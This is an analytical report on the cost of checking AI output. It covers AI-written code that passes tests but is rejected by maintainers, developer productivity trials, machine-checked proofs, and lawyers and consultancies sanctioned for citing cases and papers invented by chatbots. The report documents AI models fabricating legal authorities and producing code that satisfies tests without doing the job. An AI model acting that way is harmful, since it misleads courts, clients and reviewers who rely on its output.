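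Programmers check code partly with automated tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. If a chatbot writes a function to calculate monthly loan payments, a test with a known loan exposes a wrong formula in a fraction of a second, and programmers can easily rerun the test after every change. The test won't show that the function crashes when the interest rate is zero unless someone included that case. It also won't show that the firm's software already contains such a function, or that the customer wanted weekly payments. Finding these problems usually takes a person who knows the project.

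METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined how many problems automated tests miss. It used code from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix real faults in open-source software and tests decide whether they succeeded. The Decoder reports that four developers who maintain three of these software projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after adjusting for the fact that maintainers also reject some human contributions. According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, the reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to do the main job.

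Suppose that 60 of 100 AI contributions pass the tests and that maintainers would reject 30 of those. If the 40 that failed were all bad, the tests caught 40 of 70 bad contributions with little effort. But if a project accepted everything that passed, half of the contributions it accepted would be unacceptable. Tests alone would be enough for a throwaway script, but not for software that thousands of people use.

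Maintainers may reject code that has no errors in the ordinary sense if it is so hard to read that the next programmer will waste an afternoon on it. The person who requested the fix may not count that afternoon as a loss, but maintainers do because they have to maintain the code. The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work after comments. Newer agents may do better, and METR does not claim that the rejections reflect a fundamental limit.

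### Reviewers as a bottleneck

If AI produces code faster than people can review it, firms have to spend more time on review or accept more errors. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied this with records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The records cover about 300 million events, including code submissions, assigned tasks and meetings, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI at different times, assuming the firms would otherwise have developed in similar ways.

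After firms adopted coding agents, which can complete long tasks partly on their own, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pieces of code for review. The number of finished tasks did not clearly rise, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of submissions needed revision.

Reviewers spent longer and asked for more changes, which suggests that they at least partly kept their standards and finished less of the work as a result. If their total time had stayed the same, 23% more submissions would have left them about 19% less time for each one. Some of the additional comments may just reflect longer submissions, since the amount of code grew slightly faster than the number of submissions.

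These records show what happened to all of a firm's code, including code that people wrote. They don't show how much of the AI-written code programmers accepted, edited or later removed. Tracking each AI-written line until someone changed or deleted it would measure revealed tolerance more directly, although programmers may delete good code because the product has changed.

### Whether AI saves time after the checking

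In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly assigning each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers had expected AI to make them faster. People may therefore keep using a tool because they overestimate how much time it saves, even if they judge realistically how often it is wrong.

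The result of METR's first trial is now out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new participants, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low an estimate of the time saved, because many developers avoided working without AI.

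Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Others declined to take part at all, although METR paid $50 an hour for work on projects they chose. The drop in pay from $150 an hour in the first trial probably contributed.

Giving up paid work is stronger evidence of what a tool is worth to someone than a survey answer. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If the two hours include all the checking, the three-option rule puts the error limit for checked use at 90%, so this developer could discard most of the output and still save time. Another hesitated to join the second trial because "I really like using AI!" These developers don't show the reluctant compliance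 that Viana and colleagues describe in graduate students.

Reports of large time savings have become less common, however. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who reported saving at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. If that is accurate, some of the time developers save becomes work for their leaders. Both findings rest on people's own estimates, which were badly wrong in METR's first trial. Developers who now use AI for everything may also have forgotten how long their work used to take.

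The newest experiment gave everyone AI, which avoids the problem of participants who refuse to work without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much time either one saves over working without AI. A program's running time is also easy for a computer to measure, and the gain could be smaller on work that people have to judge by reading.

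### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, computers can sometimes do nearly all the checking. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch, a site that follows withdrawn research, reported that month. In November, the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

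Such code is written for a proof checker like Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. If a wrong sign breaks the argument, a step fails, however convincing the surrounding text is. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, since a slightly wrong definition would give a correct proof of something else. This check usually takes far less time than following a long proof.

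The three-option rule allows an error rate close to 100% when checking takes almost no effort and catches nearly every error. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and had solved or made progress on about 9% of them. A chatbot that succeeded this rarely would be useless to someone who had to read every attempt, but it can be very valuable if a computer can discard the failures.

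The other 55% of the manuscripts, about 400 papers, came without such code, so mathematicians have to check them by hand. The three withdrawals out of 722 (0.4%) don't show the error rate, because nobody could read the rest in one day.

### When readers have to check by hand

In most fields, a proof checker can't verify a paper's results. To check them, a biologist may have to repeat an experiment, and an economist may have to rerun the analysis and question the data. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models what happens in such fields when AI reduces the effort needed to write papers but not the effort needed to check them.

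Each author in the model has a reputation ρ, which is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. Using a correct result is worth *V* to a reader, and using an incorrect one does damage *D*. The reader has three options:

- Ignoring the paper gives 0.
- Trusting it without checking gives ρ*V* − (1 − ρ)*D* on average.
- Checking it, and using it only if it is correct, gives ρ*V* − *k*, where *k* is the cost of a check.

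Readers do better by checking than by ignoring when ρ is above *k*/*V*, and better by checking than by trusting when ρ is below 1 − *k*/*D*. They therefore check only authors with middling reputations. If *V* is 1 and *D* is 2, their choices are as follows.

| Cost of a check (*k*) | Readers ignore authors whose papers are correct | Readers check | Readers trust unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | less than 10% of the time | 10% to 95% | 95% or more |
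| 0.4 | less than 40% of the time | 40% to 80% | 80% or more |
| 0.67 or more | less than 67% of the time | nobody | 67% or more |

As checking becomes harder, the error rate that readers accept without checking rises from 5% to 20% and then to 33%. Their view of errors stays the same, since *V* and *D* are the same in every row. They also stop reading lesser-known authors whose work they would once have checked and often found correct.

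When papers take less effort to write, readers can check a smaller share of them, because attention is limited and time spent on one paper is not available for another. A field that can check 1,000 papers a year can cover half of 2,000 papers but only 5% of 20,000. As the effort of writing approaches zero, so does the share of papers that anyone checks, until only reputation counts. The process reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking proportionally faster than the effort of writing. Proof checkers could do this for parts of mathematics, but they can't repeat a biology experiment.

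The model also applies to journals, which can reject a paper unread, send it to referees or accept it largely on its author's name. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which reputation affected even referees who had agreed to check a paper. The referees judged the same paper under different names. Of those who saw only the name of its Nobel Prize-winning co-author, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior co-author's name.

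Readers could also ask an AI to summarise all the papers on a question and report the majority view. This works well if the papers make independent mistakes, but papers with answers copied from the same AI all make the same one. Suppose that 40% of papers contain an answer copied from an AI that happens to be wrong, and that the rest are careful papers, which are right 80% of the time. Then only 48% of all papers are right (80% of the remaining 60%), so the summary gives the wrong answer. In this example, the summary is wrong whenever more than 37.5% of papers contain the copied answer. If journals also use AI referees that reject half of the papers that disagree with the AI, that threshold drops to about 17%.

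Comparing answers from different AI systems would help less than one might expect, because the systems often make the same mistakes. Kuhle cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. The graduate students who compared several chatbots were right to look for disagreement, but agreement should have reassured them less than confirmation from a source that doesn't depend on a language model.

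Kuhle derives these results from assumptions and does not test them on data about what researchers read. The model also treats reputation as fixed and known, but established authors earned much of their reputation before they could use AI to write papers. If one of them starts publishing results that nobody has verified, readers who no longer check that author's work will be slow to find out.

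## Law and finance: use where a named person answers for mistakes

A lawyer who signs a brief answers to the court for every case it cites. Under the three-option rule, this accountability should lead lawyers to check AI output more, or to stop using AI where checking takes too long. In laboratory experiments, students who had to answer for their accuracy followed an automated aid less blindly. Legal practice lets us test the prediction outside the laboratory, because most lawyers now use AI and courts publish many of their mistakes.

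### *Mata v. Avianca* and later penalties

In *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers whose research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases used ChatGPT to defend their client's injury claim against an airline. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them write to their client and to every judge they had falsely named as the author of an opinion. The case is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher.

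Penalties since then have varied widely, partly because judges consider how lawyers respond when someone finds the error. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, compared several court orders.

| Case | Penalty | How the lawyers had responded |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (June 2023) | $5,000 | Stood by the invented cases |
| *People v. Crabill* (November 2023) | Suspension for a year and a day, of which 90 days served | Did not alert the court and falsely blamed an intern |
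| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (December 2025 and March 2026) | $110,204 | Deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims they had supported |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026) | $2,500 | Did not fully accept responsibility |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026) | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court | Corrected the brief without disclosing AI use or apologising |

Courts have also declined to punish lawyers when they found no bad faith. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) discusses one such case, *United States v. Cohen*. A lawyer who admits a mistake quickly can therefore expect a smaller penalty. This encourages honesty after a mistake but weakens the incentive to check beforehand.

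Courts usually penalize the lawyers responsible for the filing, and sometimes their firm. In one case Brinsa describes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, a court made the chair of a firm's AI subcommittee pay $2,500 himself after he filed quotations that did not exist. It did not penalize the firm, which had a written AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two. The third, a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute, took responsibility for its errors anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

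Clients can also suffer for a lawyer's mistakes, although they seldom choose the research tool. A New York judge ended a case as a sanction for a lawyer's false citations, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

### Lawyers use AI more and worry about it more

Many lawyers use AI despite these penalties. The State Bar of Texas, in *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026), reports that use among Texas attorneys rose from 30% to 62% in two years. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports that 83% of more than 700 lawyers surveyed use AI, and that competition is the main reason firms adopt it. Lawyers interested in AI may be more likely to answer such surveys, so the true shares could be lower.

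Lawyers, too, use AI for risky tasks. Legal research was the most common use in Texas, and an invented case in that research can lead to a fine. Of the Texas attorneys who used AI, 63% used ChatGPT, about twice the share who used Westlaw's CoCounsel, the most popular tool made for lawyers.

At the same time, lawyers have become more worried about errors. LexisNexis's *Scaling up* reports that 94% of 543 UK legal professionals surveyed in mid-2026 used AI, and that the share concerned about false or invented output had risen from 57% in early 2024 to 83%. LexisNexis sells AI tools based on its own legal sources, so it benefits from worries about other tools. But Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* also found that the share with a positive view of AI fell from 38% to 16% in a year among law firm attorneys who use it up to twice a week.

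Personal responsibility may reduce AI use among barristers, who argue cases in court. In the UK survey, 52% of them used AI at least weekly, compared with 78% of lawyers in large firms, and they were slightly more worried about false output than other respondents. However, most barristers are self-employed and have no firm to choose and pay for a tool. Only 3% of barristers said AI was already part of their organisation's strategy and operations, compared with 57% of lawyers in large firms. The survey can't separate the effect of answering to a judge from that of working alone.

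### The chance that anyone notices

A fine deters lawyers only if they expect someone to notice the mistake. Opposing lawyers have a reason to look for fake citations, because courts sometimes order the offender to pay for their time. In Illinois, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found the fakes, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). But opponents can miss them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, the other side seems to have learned of the invented citations only when the court raised them. The court therefore refused to order any payment to the opposing lawyers, according to *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026).

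Nobody knows what share of false citations goes unnoticed, but that share affects whether checking is worthwhile. Take the example of the lawyer with a ten-minute check. If a false case always loses the lawyer 6,000 minutes, checking is worthwhile once more than 0.17% of the chatbot's lists contain one. If someone notices only one faulty brief in ten, and an unnoticed one does no harm, the average loss falls to 600 minutes and the threshold rises to about 1.9%. If someone notices only one in 100, checking is never worthwhile.

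Language models' error rates have often been above both thresholds. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had been ChatGPT's free default between late 2023 and late 2025. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name and reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1.

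If each citation has a 6.57% chance of being hallucinated, a brief with ten independent citations has about a 49% chance of containing at least one hallucinated case. If others notice one faulty brief in ten, a lawyer who skips the check loses about 300 minutes on average, while checking takes about 40 minutes including rework. On these assumptions, skipping the check makes sense only if others notice fewer than about one faulty brief in 75. Low odds of detection could explain why some lawyers don't check, but many of them probably also underestimate the error rate.

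### Why lawyers skip the check

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025, and found that many of the lawyers had not understood that AI tools can be inaccurate. That excuse is less convincing for ChatGPT after years of news reports, but lawyers may still trust tools that legal publishers sell. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which those tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and general-purpose models on at least 58%. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

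Other lawyers say they had no time. In Pfefferkorn's sample, 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers, and she describes lawyers with heavy caseloads, too little support and health or family problems. Small practices make up much of the profession, and their lawyers may appear in court more often or have less money for research tools, so the 90% doesn't show that they are more careless. Lawyers who share the work on a brief may also sign it believing that a colleague has checked it.

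Checking a citation can also take longer than it seems. Anyone with access to a legal database can quickly look up whether a case exists, but they must read the decision to find out whether it supports the argument. Demir reports that in 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database, someone cited a real authority for something it did not support. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document and cite lesser-known cases, which are harder to check.

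Limited access to court decisions makes checking cases harder. Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers routinely charge up to $100 per search, and free US collections are incomplete. In Canada, a free public database covers all courts, and one tribunal could reasonably expect people to check a case with "a simple search". An American without a subscription may have to pay for access or visit a law library to do the same check.

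AI can do some of the checking, but a careful lawyer would still have a lot to read. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI agents search for them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong, so a lawyer would have spent much of the time investigating passages that were correct. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding agent, was right about 76.1% of the passages it flagged but found only 62.8% of the errors.

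Demir tested the harder question of whether a model can detect that no suitable authority is available. Demir gave each model a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings (legal conclusions) the court had cited a case for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir removed the correct holding, so the right answer was "none". Six generative language models chose a holding anyway in 38% to 86% of these passages. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the passages that included the correct holding. A lawyer using Jev would get fewer wrong authorities but would have to look up many good ones by hand.

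### A count without a denominator

Charlotin's database had 2,203 entries in October 2026, of which 1,264 were from that year. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Vaquill found that 885 of the 1,492 US entries listed on 12 October involved people who represented themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction, while others recorded warnings or orders to explain the error.

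Entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 2026. These counts alone don't show whether the error rate rose or fell, because that depends on how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. If they prepared 100,000 in 2025 and 300,000 by October 2026, the share that led to an entry would have fallen from about 0.21% to 0.12%. If they prepared 100,000 in each period, it would have risen to 0.36%.

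Even with that number, the database would show only the share of filings with errors that courts noticed and discussed. Judges and opponents have become more alert, which raises the count even if lawyers aren't making more mistakes. An entry can also cover one false citation or many. A Florida lawyer's filings contained at least 46 hallucinations, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

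*The New Pro Se* (2026) estimated how many complaints from people without lawyers were drafted with AI. It analysed the writing style of complaints in US federal civil rights and certain other cases, excluding those on standard forms. It attributed 13.9% of the complaints filed since generative AI became widely available to AI-like drafting. It did not measure how many contained false citations, so it gives no error rate. Checking a random sample of filings by hand, including those nobody had challenged, would give a much better estimate of that rate.

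### Whether sanctions keep lawyers checking

Cao (2026) argues in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* that verification persists in law because of sanctions. In Cao's model, people check work as long as the benefit of telling good work from bad outweighs the effort of checking. Sanctions make a bad filing more damaging, so Cao concludes that lawyers "now check AI-generated briefs before filing". As evidence, Cao cites a 2023 New York ruling that punished lawyers for fabricated citations and a 2023 Pennsylvania order about certifying AI use. These documents show how courts reacted, but not how lawyers behaved afterwards.

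Later cases show that the claim doesn't hold for lawyers in general. Hundreds have filed unchecked citations since 2023, and some did so again after a warning. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to repeat the mistake and then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample were involved in more than one case, and courts called out one of them four times in 30 days. Judges have written that lighter penalties failed to deter lawyers.

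Sanctions may still have made many lawyers check more, because the database doesn't record the lawyers who did. In May 2026, Charlotin told Scientific American that decisions had levelled off at about 350 to 400 a quarter. The October total implies about 400 a quarter for 2026, so the plateau seems to have held. If lawyers and litigants were using AI for more filings over the same period, a steady count could mean that courts noticed errors in a smaller share of those filings.

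But some of the plateau may come from how the database is compiled. Charlotin told Bloomberg Law in December 2025 that keeping it up was "starting to feel a bit too much". It had about 712 entries then, but by October 2026 it included 939 from before 2026. So over 200 older decisions were added late, and the figures for recent months will probably rise too.

New court rules may allow a better test. Judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI, ranging from disclosure requirements to bans, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). Florida now requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule but declined to adopt one. Researchers could check random samples of filings from before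 and after a rule like Florida's took effect, and compare them with filings from courts that made no change.

Larger penalties might lead people without lawyers to use chatbots less rather than check them more. These people often can't afford a lawyer or a legal database, so they have strong reasons to use a chatbot but little ability to check its output. Liu and colleagues warn that they may eventually abandon AI if courts keep raising sanctions without making verification easier. The three-option rule predicts this when the loss from an error rises and checking remains hard.

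### When a firm answers to its client

Consultants answer mainly to the client who pays them. In August 2025, Deloitte delivered an A$439,000 report to an Australian government department. According to *Why do AI models hallucinate*, in the newsletter dustincoledata, the report misspelled a judge's name, attributed invented quotations to her, cited nonexistent papers and named a second judge who did not exist. Deloitte later refunded part of its fee.

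The refund shows that a client can make a firm bear some of the loss from unverified work, whichever employee or tool produced the error. But the firm returned only part of its fee, and a department that relied on a false legal argument could lose far more. Like the firms in Catalini and colleagues' model, a consultancy that counts only its own loss will check too little, though the risk to its reputation may lead it to check somewhat more.

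Other firms withdrew reports even after the publicity about Deloitte. According to the same newsletter, EY withdrew a report in May 2026 after 16 of its 27 citations proved to be fabricated, misattributed or broken. KPMG withdrew one in June after an outside analysis could confirm only 5 of its 45 citations. Either report may have been written before the Deloitte case became known, and nobody has counted the reports that consultants checked properly.

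### How much output a person still has to check

A firm can also set a standard before it lets employees use a tool. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, compared two such standards on six financial document tasks, including extracting terms from fund documents, screening names against a list and checking whether account balances add up. Four language models did each task in three versions: a plain version, one that had to cite sources and state its confidence, and one that also checked its own work. Ahuja ran each of the 72 configurations three times.

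To pass the easier standard, a configuration had to get everything right once, on one case, as in a sales demonstration. The stricter "production" standard required at least 99% accuracy across all cases and runs, and the same answer each time for the same input. It also required that at least 95% of cited passages appear in the source, and that stated confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones reasonably well. Of the 72 configurations, 57 passed the easier standard and 32 met the production standard.

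Of the 25 configurations that passed only the demonstration, 22 were not accurate enough. The other three were accurate enough but gave different answers to the same input. A manager watching a single successful run would not have discovered either problem.

Ahuja then estimated how much output a person would have to check to leave no more than 1% of all items wrong. The person would check the model's least confident answers first. Ahuja used half of the cases to choose the confidence level below which answers need checking, and the other half to test it.

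| Version | Accuracy | Output to check | Configurations that stayed within the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Cites sources and states confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Also checks its own work | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

Suppose the second version extracts 1,000 figures and gets 52 wrong. A reviewer who checks the 490 least certain figures can leave at most 10 errors among the other 510, so the 490 must contain at least 42 errors. If the reviewer misses one in ten of these 42, about 14 errors remain, which exceeds the limit. Ahuja's estimate doesn't account for errors the reviewer misses, which experiments on checking suggest are common.

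The version with sources and confidence needed about half as much checking as the plain version, even though it was slightly less accurate. As in Gans's model, knowing where a tool is likely to be wrong can save more work than a small gain in accuracy. But this version was also somewhat less safe, since three of its 20 configurations exceeded the 1% limit. Ahuja's abstract says that only the self-checking version exceeded the limit, but the detailed results contradict this.

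The 100% for the plain version also follows partly from how Ahuja defined the problem. Without a confidence score, there is no basis for choosing which outputs to skip, so the method requires a full check even for extracting terms from fund documents, where every configuration was perfectly accurate. A firm that saw no errors in a large pilot might reasonably check only a random sample, but on less predictable tasks that would miss most errors.

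Ahuja is an independent researcher, and the production standard reflects one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs. A bank might accept 98% accuracy for an internal summary but demand far more for a report to its regulator. Ahuja also did not measure how often staff make mistakes on the same documents, whereas the Swedish physicians who set limits for medical AI could compare it with human performance.

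Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which made correct answers easy to establish but lacked the poor scans and inconsistent wording of real paperwork. On the two tasks with real fund documents, no configuration met all the criteria. When models summarised these documents, their stated confidence was barely better than chance at identifying errors. The 49% could therefore be too optimistic for ordinary office use.

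### What slows adoption in firms

Ahuja measured how well tools performed, not whether any bank delayed or rejected them. Surveys of legal professionals address adoption more directly and suggest that inaccuracy is one of several obstacles. A sponsored article on the D.C. Bar's website reports that 39% of respondents considered lack of trust in the results a significant barrier, compared with 46% for data security and 42% for ethical issues. In the State Bar of Texas survey, non-users most often cited ethical concerns (59%). These concerns may overlap with accuracy, since a lawyer's professional duties include keeping client information confidential and telling the court the truth.

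Firms also adopt AI more slowly than the people who work in them. LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of more than 1,300 legal professionals surveyed used generative AI for work. Most law firms still had no formal AI policy or training programme. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* reports that vetting tools, training staff and setting rules held back adoption at the large firm BCLP, while lawyers needed little encouragement. Concerns about accuracy can delay adoption indirectly, because vetting a tool includes checking whether it is reliable.

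Checking a tool's output can also limit what a firm gains from adopting it. In LexisNexis's UK survey, 29% of respondents said AI was already part of their organisation's strategy and operations, while 43% said their organisation was experimenting but making slow progress. One in-house legal leader said AI produced drafts faster, but reviewing them could take as long as writing them. An organisation in this position may use AI for research and summaries while its lawyers still write important documents themselves, and a survey would count it as an adopter.
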